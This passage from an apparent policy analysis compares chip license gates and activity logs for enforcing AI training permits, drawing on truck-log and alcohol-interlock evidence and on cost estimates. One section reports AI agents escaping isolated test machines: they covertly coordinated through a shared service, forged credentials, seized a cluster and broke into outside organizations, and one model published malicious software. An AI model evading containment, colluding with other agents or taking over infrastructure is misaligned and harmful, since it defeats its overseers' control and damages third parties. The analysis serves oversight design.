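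Foreign buyers have more reason to worry, because they usually have less influence over the government that holds the key. A buyer with 6.8-day licenses and one spare license per chip would lose its whole cluster within two weeks of a refusal. That cluster might support hospitals or public services as well as AI training. China showed a similar worry when it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

A buyer could protect itself by holding a year's supply of licenses, about 54 per chip, but the gate could not stop a forbidden run during that year. Another option is for the seller's government, the buyer's government and a neutral body to each hold a key, with two signatures required for a license. The seller's government could not shut down the buyer's chips on its own, but it also could not stop a dangerous run without persuading the neutral body to withhold its signature. If the permits relied on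 logs instead, a foreign government that distrusted the logs could turn inspectors away and its chips would still work.

### Safeguards and what they cost in prevention

A law could require the regulator to issue licenses if it had not refused the permit within a set time, such as 30 days. This would stop officials from using delay as an undeclared refusal. But it would also let a developer start an unexamined run whenever the regulator was short of staff, and a dishonest applicant might submit thousands of confusing pages just before the deadline. If silence counted as refusal instead, as it does for reconsideration requests under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would gain only the right to appeal sooner.

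*Resourced Authority* would let people challenge a finding that an AI agent had caused harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. An appeal over a training license is worth little to a developer whose chips are idle until it is decided. Temporary licenses would let the developer keep training, but during a 30-day appeal the 29,000-chip cluster could complete 30 percent of a 10^26 run. A reasonable compromise would be to give temporary licenses only to runs the regulator had already approved. A new run would have to wait for the result of the appeal, so the gate could still keep it from starting.

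Automatic renewal would keep neglect or political delay from stopping approved runs. The service would keep issuing licenses unless an official signed an order to stop, with reasons that a court could review. This would weaken prevention only slightly if officials were watching the run, because after such an order the chips would still stop once they had used the licenses already issued. If nobody was watching, an approved run that had become dangerous would continue, so the regulator would need regular reports from the chips or the developer.

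Emergency licenses would cover an outage of the service. Each chip could hold one three-day license in reserve, signed with a separate key so that it would still work if the main key failed. The regulator would replace a used license only after confirming the outage. A developer could misuse the reserve to do another 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent of the run, and the regulator would have one more key to protect. A baseline ruleset could protect small clusters during a longer failure.

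Together, these allowances could let the cluster do another 4.7 × 10^25 operations after the regulator refused to renew an approved run. That is nearly half of the 10^26 run and almost five times the European threshold. This assumes that the refusal came just after every chip had started a 6.8-day license, and that each chip also had an ordinary spare, an emergency license and temporary licenses for a 30-day appeal. In that case, the gate would take effect almost as slowly as a log with regular inspections.

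A law could allow faster action only for specific dangers, such as a model that had escaped its test environment. Two of the three key holders would have to sign an order canceling the right to temporary licenses, and the order would expire after a week unless a court extended it. But chips that check licenses offline could not receive the order and would run until they had used up the licenses they already held, so faster action would still depend on issuing small licenses from the start.

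## Truck logs and ignition interlocks: evidence from road safety

No regulator has used chips to enforce a training permit, but road-safety agencies have tried both gates and after-the-fact logs on a large scale. Since December 2017, the United States has required nearly all long-haul truckers to keep electronic logs of their working hours. Inspectors read the logs afterward, and the device never stops the truck. An alcohol interlock is a gate that keeps a car from starting if the driver fails a breath test. Courts and licensing agencies impose interlocks mainly on convicted drunk drivers.

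### What the truck logs changed

The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20 percent of bus and large-truck crashes involve fatigue. To limit fatigue, federal law lets truckers drive no more than 11 hours in a 14-hour working day. But most are paid only for the miles they drive, as FreightWaves explains, and with a paper log they could write down fewer hours than they drove. An electronic logging device (ELD) records driving time automatically from the engine. The Department of Transportation predicted that requiring ELDs would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

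The main study of the mandate is *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021). It used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The control group was eight large carriers that had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. Any change that occurred at small carriers but not at these eight was probably due to the mandate.

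The logs clearly reduced hours violations. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that before the mandate, 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log. The share fell to 8.0 percent in the first months of the mandate and to 6.0 percent after April 2018, when penalties increased, then leveled off. The researchers think some drivers kept breaking the rule because inspections were rare. There were four million inspections in 20 months for about two million truckers, or slightly more than one per driver a year.

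After the mandate, crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, even when the researchers adjusted for freight volume and the number of carriers. Crashes there may have risen, but the evidence for that is weak. The University of Arkansas press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, gives an 11.6 percent increase for owner-operators, but that compares raw counts, so more trucks or more miles could explain it. The researchers could also have missed a small benefit, because the predicted reduction was less than half a percent of the more than 400,000 large-truck crashes that police report in a typical year.

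Drivers seem to have made up for lost hours by hurrying. At one-truck carriers, violations for speeding, tailgating and other unsafe driving rose by 26 percent, according to the University of Arkansas' summary. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, in which people monitored more closely for one offense commit more of another.

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes this. The analyst found that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after, and suggests that drivers slowed down because many ELDs also report speed to the employer. But the mandate was already in force for part of the earlier period, and the two periods cover different seasons. Speeding may have fallen at large fleets while rising at the smallest carriers.

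The Department of Transportation told Congress that hours violations had fallen from 1.19 percent of driver inspections in December 2017 to 0.77 percent four years later, according to FreightWaves' *DOT: ‘Confounding factors’ hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*. But the department also could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a new drug-testing database.

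A compute log could shift behavior in a similar way. A developer close to the threshold might train a smaller model and use more computation to run it, which most threshold laws do not count. A log of total operations could do more harm, because testing a model for dangerous abilities would use up the same allowance as training it. A developer near its limit could then save operations by testing less. The regulator could exclude tests from the count, but only if the log made it possible to distinguish them from training, as weight snapshots do.

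The truck logs had benefits besides safety. The government had estimated that an ELD would cost up to $419 a year and save $809 in paperwork per driver. Some drivers said the logs had stopped dispatchers from pushing them to work illegal hours. An engineer whose manager wanted to hide a training run might welcome the same protection.

### False truck logs

On November 12, 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed 133 electronic logging devices (ELDs) from its list of registered devices, its largest removal ever. According to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026), some providers allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving, and others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs reportedly made trips look shorter by showing trucks traveling at up to 130 miles an hour.

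Manufacturers certify their own ELDs, though the American Trucking Associations wants outside certification. An AI regulator should require outside certification from the start, since a chipmaker that certified its own logging chips would be judging a product its biggest customers had to use. Simple checks would also help. An inspector can reject a log that shows a truck going 130 miles an hour, and could similarly question a chip log that didn't match the electricity bill. Hashes stored while the chip was running would prevent anyone from substituting false records at the last minute.

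Cheating on logs may also point to other problems. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an inspectors' organization, looked at carriers caught tampering with ELDs during a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that these carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than that of other carriers. This association does not show that tampering caused the crashes. Even so, a regulator that found a false log would have good reason to inspect the rest of the company's safety work.

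### How an interlock works

The driver blows into an ignition interlock on the dashboard, and the car will not start if the driver's alcohol level is above a set limit. The limit is usually 0.02 grams per deciliter, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime-prevention programs. The legal limit for driving is 0.08 in most states, so the interlock stops some people who could legally drive another car.

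After the car starts, an ignition interlock requires another breath test every 20 to 30 minutes. If the driver fails, it sounds the horn and flashes the lights until the driver turns the car off. It does not cut the engine, since stopping a car in traffic could kill someone. A license gate could likewise require a valid license to start a training run, then alert the regulator rather than stop the run if the license lapsed. The reason for not stopping the run would be weaker, though, because a developer can restart it from a checkpoint and lose only time and money.

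An interlock also logs breath tests and engine use, and the offender must bring the car in every 30 to 60 days so that a technician can check for failed tests and tampering. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes this supervision as essential and suggests that it may account for some of the benefit. Studies of interlocks therefore measure the combined effect of a gate and a log, and cannot show how well the gate would work alone.

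### Results with the device fitted and after removal

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, most of which compared offenders with interlocks to offenders with suspended licenses. The interlock groups were rearrested for drunk driving less often, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Evidence | While fitted | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nine earlier studies (median) | 75% lower | 7% lower |
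| Maryland randomized trial | 64% lower | 33% higher, within the range of chance |
| New Mexico, first-time offenders | 61% lower | 18% lower, within the range of chance |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 65% lower | 9% lower, within the range of chance |

In most of these studies, offenders could choose whether to have an interlock, and those who accepted tended to be older and better off, so they might have reoffended less anyway. The Maryland trial avoids this problem by assigning offenders at random. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, 17 of 698 offenders in the interlock group reoffended, compared with 46 of 689 in the other group. The difference is large, even though only 64 percent of the interlock group had the device installed. Reoffending returned to normal after the interlocks were removed, which is further evidence that the interlocks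 themselves had reduced it.

It also suggests that interlocks prevent drunk driving without making drivers less inclined to do it. Elder and colleagues recommend combining them with alcohol treatment, or removing them only after several months without a failed test. A license gate would not change a developer's reasons for wanting a larger model either, so its effect would probably end when the licensing requirement did.

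The effect on crashes is less certain. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times as many crashes of all kinds as offenders with suspended licenses, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times as many, probably because people with interlocks could drive legally and drove more. In California, drivers with interlocks also crashed more than suspended drivers, but about as often as the general public. An interlock is a more lenient penalty than a suspension because it lets an offender drive to work sober. A regulator could use a chip gate the same way, letting a developer that had broken the rules continue training with the gate in place instead of banning it from large runs.

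### State laws and the case for targeting offenders

*Impact of state ignition interlock laws on alcohol-involved crash deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared whole states instead of individual offenders. Between 2004 and 2013, 18 states began requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving. The study compared changes in their death rates with those in the other 32 states, using data from 1999 to 2013. States with the requirement had 4.7 alcohol-involved crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 5.5 elsewhere. That is 15 percent lower, though given the margin of error the difference could be from about 2 to 27 percent.

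A rough calculation casts some doubt on the full 15 percent. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40 percent of drinking drivers killed in crashes had a previous drunk-driving offense. In New Mexico, which tried hard to expand its program, only a quarter of drivers caught for drunk driving had interlocks in 2006. If interlocks stopped 75 percent of drunk driving by a quarter of previous offenders, deaths would fall by about 7 percent. A 15 percent drop would have required much higher participation or laws that also discouraged other drivers. CrimeSolutions also reports that a check on ten states with better alcohol-test data found no significant difference between alcohol-involved crashes and others, although ten states is a small sample.

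More recent evidence also favors interlock laws that cover all offenders. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) compared states from 2001 to 2019. According to a later review, *Motor Vehicle Safety*, laws covering all offenders were associated with 26 percent fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes, and laws covering only repeat offenders with 9 percent fewer.

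It makes sense to put interlocks on offenders' cars because convicted drunk drivers are 4.1 times as likely as the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash while intoxicated. A gate aimed at them burdens few sober people for each drunk trip it prevents. But 60 to 65 percent of the drinking drivers killed in crashes had no previous offense, so no law limited to convicted drivers could have put interlocks in their cars. Any AI scheme that gates developers only after a violation has the same serious weakness, because the first violation might be the one that does the damage.

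Offenders also avoid interlocks when they can. Usually, fewer than 10 percent of eligible offenders joined a program. Many preferred a suspended license, often because they planned to drive anyway, and some claimed to have no car. When one Indiana county threatened house arrest as the alternative, participation rose to 62 percent. In Washington State, tougher laws led to more interlocks and fewer repeat offenses, but prosecutors and courts also reduced more charges to offenses that did not require an interlock, according to IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives*. An AI regulator might be similarly reluctant to record a formal violation if doing so automatically put a gate on a major company's chips.

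### False refusals and the plan for every new car

Early interlock designers tried to detect drunkenness by testing a driver's reaction time. Reaction times vary so much among sober people that the device locked out many sober drivers, and manufacturers turned to breath tests, which measure alcohol much more directly. The interlock studies mainly counted arrests and crashes, so they show little about how often a modern device locks out a sober driver.

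False refusals matter more when everyone has an interlock. If an interlock wrongly refused one start in 10,000 and each car started three times a day, the roughly 200,000 interlocks in use in the United States in 2009 would have refused about 60 sober drivers a day. In 100 million ordinary cars, the same device would refuse 30,000 a day.

Congress has nevertheless ordered a gate for all new cars. In the 2021 infrastructure law, it directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The system must work passively, so the driver does not have to blow into anything. It could measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, or detect signs of impairment in the way a person drives. With the last method, as with the old reaction test, a tired or ill driver may look drunk.

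Critics call the technology a kill switch. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* reports one mechanic's claim that the government will be able to shut off people's cars. The law does not require remote access. The car's own system would control whether it can be driven, so no official would have to approve the trip, though the system could still leave a sober person stranded. The objection is much stronger against a chip license, because an official can refuse to sign it.

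NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for the rule and has published only an early request for comments. Carmakers must get at least two years to comply after a final rule, so one issued now could not take effect before the end of 2028. In July 2026, Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, both disputed rumors that the devices were about to arrive. Interlocks for convicted drivers were already available under programs in 47 states by 2011. The public has accepted a gate for convicted drivers more easily than one for everybody.

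### How AI developers differ from drivers

Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, while the United States has about two million truckers and arrests some 1.4 million people a year for drunk driving. With so few developers, an AI regulator could read every log and visit every large data center several times a year, so it would not have to accept the 5 or 6 percent of violations that persisted among owner-operators. But it would learn more slowly whether its rules worked, because it could not compare thousands of similar companies with and without a gate.

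The harm is also different. Drunk driving kills thousands of Americans every year, so an interlock that prevents 75 percent of an offender's drunk trips is clearly worthwhile. If a single forbidden training run could cause an irreversible disaster, a gate that stopped three out of four such runs would be much less reassuring. This is the best argument for gating developers with clean records, and the road evidence cannot refute it because no road study has dealt with that kind of harm.

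The most important difference is that AI regulators have no equivalent of the breath test, which takes seconds to check alcohol, a known cause of impaired driving, against a fixed limit. A count of operations is a much looser guide to danger. A gate that tried to recognize training from power use and memory traffic would be closer to the old reaction-time test, which produced many false refusals.

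License gates may be harder to evade than ignition interlocks. An offender can borrow a friend's car, though Elder and colleagues cite evidence that access to a second car did not make interlocks much less effective. A developer locked out of its own chips would need to find tens of thousands of other chips, either rented or too old to have a gate.

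## The costs of preventing a run and of punishing it afterward

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits after an accident and found that the choice between them depends on four factors. Rules do better when the regulator understands the risk better than the people taking it, when those people could not pay for the damage, and when they might never be sued. The fourth factor, administrative cost, often favors lawsuits because courts get involved only after someone is hurt.

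Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted legal methods by the type of sanction, by who enforces the law and by the stage at which they enforce it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, follows the same outline and describes three stages. Officials can prevent the act, for example by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. They can punish the act itself, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers even if it never catches fire. Or they can wait until harm occurs and make whoever caused it pay.

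A license gate is meant to prevent an unpermitted run, while an activity log lets a regulator punish one afterward, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. A fine for the run itself can be much smaller than a payment for harm and still deter the developer. Suppose an unpermitted run would earn a developer $500 million and had a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the developer expected to pay only after a disaster, the threat would deter it only if it had at least $50 billion to lose. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding the run, a fine of about $560 million would be enough.

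California's maximum fine of $1 million is far below that amount. The European limit of 3 percent of turnover reaches it only for companies with annual sales of at least about $18.5 billion. A law that relied on logs would therefore need either much larger fines than the American states have set or a power to keep the model off the market, which would take away most of the gain.

### Shavell's conditions applied to AI developers

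Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favors acting after the fact. But before training starts, even the developer knows little about what the model will be able to do. Shavell observes that safety rules mostly cover things an official can judge with confidence. For example, inspectors require sprinklers in a hotel but let the owner decide how much wood to store in the basement. For AI, the comparable requirements would be sealed test environments, monitoring and protection against theft. An official can check those before a run begins, but has little basis for predicting whether the finished model will be dangerous.

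The case for prevention is stronger when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay. Shavell's example is a nuclear accident that injures tens of thousands of people and costs far more than the plant's owner has. The biggest AI developers could pay for a serious accident but probably not for a catastrophe, and a start-up could pay for neither.

An unpermitted run would be hard to hide from inspectors who sampled the chips, but the damage a model does is easier to miss. When Anthropic's models broke into three organizations in 2026, two of the organizations learned of it from Anthropic, which was still trying to reach the third. Lawsuits work badly when victims don't know they were harmed, which is a reason to punish the run itself rather than wait for damage.

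Administrative cost depends on how many runs there are. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, but the list seems to stop in mid-2025. It puts only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. In May 2026, CSIS reported a count of three above 10^26, including GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's older list puts at 6.4 × 10^25. Nobody outside the companies has a complete count for late 2026.

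Forecasts suggest that the number of models trained with very large amounts of compute is rising fast. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Even so, reviewing the runs is affordable. If developers started 50 large runs a year, an agency with 50 reviewers could assign one to each run for a full working year. Putting a gate in millions of chips to control those 50 runs is harder to justify on cost. Shavell points out that a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving at an absurd cost, and chip gates have some of the same problem.

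### A break-even example

The following example is illustrative. The prices are real, but the failure rates and the number of chips are assumptions.

Renting an H100 costs more than the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November 2026 of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines market prices with surveys of contracts, shows $2.82. At the reserved price, 30,000 idle chips cost $2.35 million a day.

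Suppose a gate has a 2 percent chance of wrongly stopping each of the 50 runs for five days. That makes one wrongful stop a year on average, at a cost of $11.7 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance each year of a fault in the licensing service that halts five million chips for three days. Such a halt would cost about $1.2 billion, or another $11.7 million a year on average. The total is $23.5 million a year, and the gate pays for its false stops if

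cut in the yearly probability of disaster > yearly cost of false stops ÷ harm from the disaster

For a disaster that costs $10 billion, the gate would have to cut the yearly probability by 0.23 percentage points, or prevent about one such disaster every 430 years. The table shows the required cut, in percentage points, for other harms and prices. The last column uses the on-demand price of Nvidia's newer B300, which overstates the cost because a run would need fewer of these faster chips.

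| Harm | H100 at $2.82 | H100 at $3.26 | B300 at $9.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| $10 billion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| $100 billion | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0067 |

Rent understates the cost of a general halt because it leaves out losses to the hospitals and businesses that depend on the chips. If those losses brought the cost to ten times the rent, the gate would need to cut the probability of a $10 billion disaster by 1.3 percentage points to justify it. Replacement chips may also be unavailable, as SemiAnalysis lists some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026.

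The table shows what each side has to believe about how much a gate reduces the risk of disaster. It can't settle the argument, because nobody can measure a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars, a gate would need to prevent only one such disaster every 43,000 years or so to make up for its false stops. False stops alone are a weak objection to gates if the possible harm is that large.

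### Waiting, paperwork and hardware

If each of the 50 runs waited one day for its permit with the chips idle, developers would lose $117 million a year, ten times as much as from wrongful stops of single runs. This loss comes from the permit requirement, so a developer that obeys the law would bear it under either hardware gates or after-the-fact logging. The developer can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work while it waits, if the gate allows that.

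There appears to be no official estimate of what either design would cost developers. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate 1 to 2 percent in extra costs, or up to 20 percent if leaders were strongly in favor. Renting five million H100s costs about $143 billion a year, so a 1 percent increase would add about $1.4 billion.

The next table compares these costs. It assumes that each of 12 developers employs ten compliance staff at $300,000 a person, and that runs last 100 days, with each chip taking a weight snapshot every ten days on average.

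| Cost | Which design | Illustrative yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, compute estimates and record-keeping | Both | $36 million |
| One idle day per run while waiting for the permit | Both | $117 million |
| Secure meter and enclosure, at 1 percent of rent | Both | $1.4 billion |
| Snapshot pauses of a tenth of a second | Log | $41 million |
| Wrongful stops and service failures | Gate | $23.5 million |

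Each design also needs public staff, with inspectors for the log and a licensing service for the gate. On these assumptions, a log with snapshots costs developers more than a gate, and one-second pauses would raise the log's cost to about $400 million. A log that recorded only totals would avoid the pauses.

Putting secure hardware in every chip is the main expense. With that included, a license gate would be worth its cost only if it cut the yearly probability of a $10 billion disaster by more than 14 percentage points, which is hardly believable. For a $1 trillion disaster, the required cut is about 0.15 points. A secure log in every chip would cost about as much, so it would be worthwhile only if it deterred runs that cheaper records would not.

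### Whether law-abiding developers need a gate

A developer that obeys the law applies for its permit and waits. A gate can affect that developer only by catching an honest mistake, such as a miscounted run, or by blocking it in error. An alert from a log would catch the miscount just as well. On this view, a gate is worth having only for developers that would otherwise break the law.

The break-even example gives a rough idea of how often developers would have to attempt unpermitted runs for the gate to be worthwhile. Suppose one unpermitted run in 20 led to a $10 billion disaster, and the gate stopped half the runs it was meant to stop. Leaving aside hardware costs, the gate would justify $23.5 million a year in false stops if the chance that some developer attempted such a run despite logs and fines were about 9 percent a year. If logs and fines deterred nine in ten attempts, developers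 would have to make nearly one attempt a year without them. That seems high for a dozen or so well-known companies. For a $100 billion disaster, the required rate falls to about one attempt in ten years, which is harder to dismiss.

A more serious weakness in the claim that honest developers need no gate is that honest companies also have accidents. Two of the most prominent had several in 2026.

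### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of machines that were meant to isolate them. The incident began on May 12, when an agent being trained with reinforcement learning left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the isolated machines. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. More agents found the notes and began using Artifactory to share ways around the restrictions.

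In early July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the message board, and the company resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. By July 8 the agents had built a new board. They were working on a test called ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the agents went looking for the answers elsewhere. On July 11 they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19, connected it to the break-in the next day and announced it on July 21.

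The announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

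The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed.

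In August, OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day that the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. In the British incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took actions they had not authorized, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

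### Whether a permit would have caught them

A license gate would almost certainly have allowed all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic could both have held valid permits, and a meter that counts operations cannot distinguish an agent solving its task from one breaking into another company.

Permit conditions might have done more. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the tests in which the break-in happened. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. A regulator could have required monitoring of every training run and test, and an inspector could have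 checked that the monitoring was in place before training began.

For Anthropic, the useful permit condition would have been an independent check that the supposedly sealed machines were sealed. But a permit limited to the training run might not have covered these tests, because they took place in a contractor's environment and some used models that Anthropic had finished training.

Officials deciding in April could not have foreseen the agents' message board, because the behavior developed during training. Regular reports would have given them a better chance of catching it. An OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant. If the permit had required staff to report any unauthorized internet access, a regulator could have ordered a pause by telephone in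 June.

The incident is also the best argument for a hardware gate. On July 13 the agents stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, and on July 19 they took control of a cluster that ran OpenAI's virtual machines. Once models control a company's computers, its software controls may no longer work. A chip that stops when its license expires would still stop, as long as the models couldn't reach the licensing key. But if the license lasts a week, the chip could take far too long to stop. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and anyone in the building can cut the power.

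OpenAI voluntarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what the company called significant cost. This is some evidence that a mostly law-abiding developer will leave chips idle after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would do so if nobody outside the company knew about the accident.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest dated from April. The records were transcripts of what the models had written and done, which no chip log would contain. For accidents of this kind, a rule requiring developers to keep such transcripts and search them promptly would help a regulator more than either chip design.

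### Cloud records and audits without new chips

A cheaper alternative requires no changes to the chips. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

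A training run of 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, which costs $226 million at $3.26 per chip-hour. A warning set at a quarter of the threshold would go off after 17 million chip-hours. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among ten providers, so the regulator would need to combine the providers' records. Training across ten companies' data centers would also be slower.

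Providers can refuse service as well as report it. Refusal acts as a gate on a single account, so it can stop one customer's job while everyone else's continues. It resembles another of Shavell's examples of cheap prevention, a tollgate that keeps oversize trucks out of a tunnel.

Companies that own their data centers would be keeping records on themselves, so auditors would have to check those records against another source, most obviously electricity use. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while 30,000 H100s at 700 watts each would use about 500,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Power use cannot show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often checking it would raise false alarms. Auditors would still need job records and interviews with staff.

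If 20 large chip owners each needed ten auditors at $300,000 per auditor, the cost would be $60 million a year, about 4 percent of the $1.4 billion for secure hardware. Auditors would miss some things that hardware would detect, particularly at a company prepared to falsify its job records for months. Neither would detect every way around a threshold. Ansari lists several, including training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains some of the larger model's abilities.

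For developers that mostly obey the law, this looks like the best value of today's options. A regulator could start next year and would learn from the audits whether companies underreport often enough to justify stronger measures.

### Logging everyone and gating a few

A graduated scheme would require logs or audited records from every developer above 10^25 operations, but gates only from some. One version would gate developers that had broken the rules. Courts do something similar when they issue injunctions against dangerous businesses, and Shavell notes that a history of harm gives a court much better information. Like interlocks for convicted drunk drivers, this version would not prevent the first violation.

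The other version would gate every run in the highest tier, regardless of the developer's record. Suppose this tier has five runs a year, each on 100,000 chips. With the same failure rates as before, wrongful stops would cost $3.9 million a year and failures of the licensing service $1.2 million, because a service failure would halt 500,000 chips instead of five million. The total of about $5 million is less than a quarter of the cost of gating everyone. The gate would cover the runs most likely to produce a model with new and dangerous abilities, and hospitals and universities would never encounter it.

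Deciding which runs belong in the top tier is harder. A threshold based on operations alone would miss a smaller model that reasons at length, and it would give developers a reason to stay just below it. Regulators could also put a developer in the top tier because of what its previous model did in tests. OpenAI's next run after July 2026 would have qualified on that basis, though OpenAI had broken no permit rule.

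Gates would not replace penalties in either version. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why neither regulation nor liability is enough alone, because regulators know too little to set the right rules and people who cause harm may escape a suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A developer with a permit and a working gate should still be liable if its model gets out.

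### Adding a gate later

The graduated scheme depends on a regulator being able to add a gate when it needs one, which it can't do if the gate requires new hardware. On Petrie and Aarne's timetable, if chipmakers began work in January 2027, gated chips would take over frontier training between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. A violator caught in 2027 would have finished many more runs by then.

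Adding the gate through a firmware update is faster, but the violator would have to install it, and the protection is weaker. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, causing the chip to accept an unauthorized version. A violator that has just lost its case might have reason to try this. Inspectors would therefore have to visit a cluster with a new firmware gate more often, at least at first.

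One option is to build a dormant gate into every chip now and switch it on only for violators. The extra circuitry would cost little in a chip that already had a secure meter, but owners who never broke a rule would have the same worries about the key holders as they would with a working gate. A reasonable middle course is to require only the parts that a log needs anyway (secure boot, protection against old firmware and a meter) and to leave out the stopping function until a legislature authorizes it.

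In the meantime, a regulator has cruder ways to stop a known violator. One of Shavell's examples of prevention is an official who locks the doors of a power plant. A cluster of 30,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so officials with a court order could lock the building or have the power cut. This would also stop ordinary work on the same machines, and it would come too late if the developer had already copied the model. If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider could close the company's account the same day.
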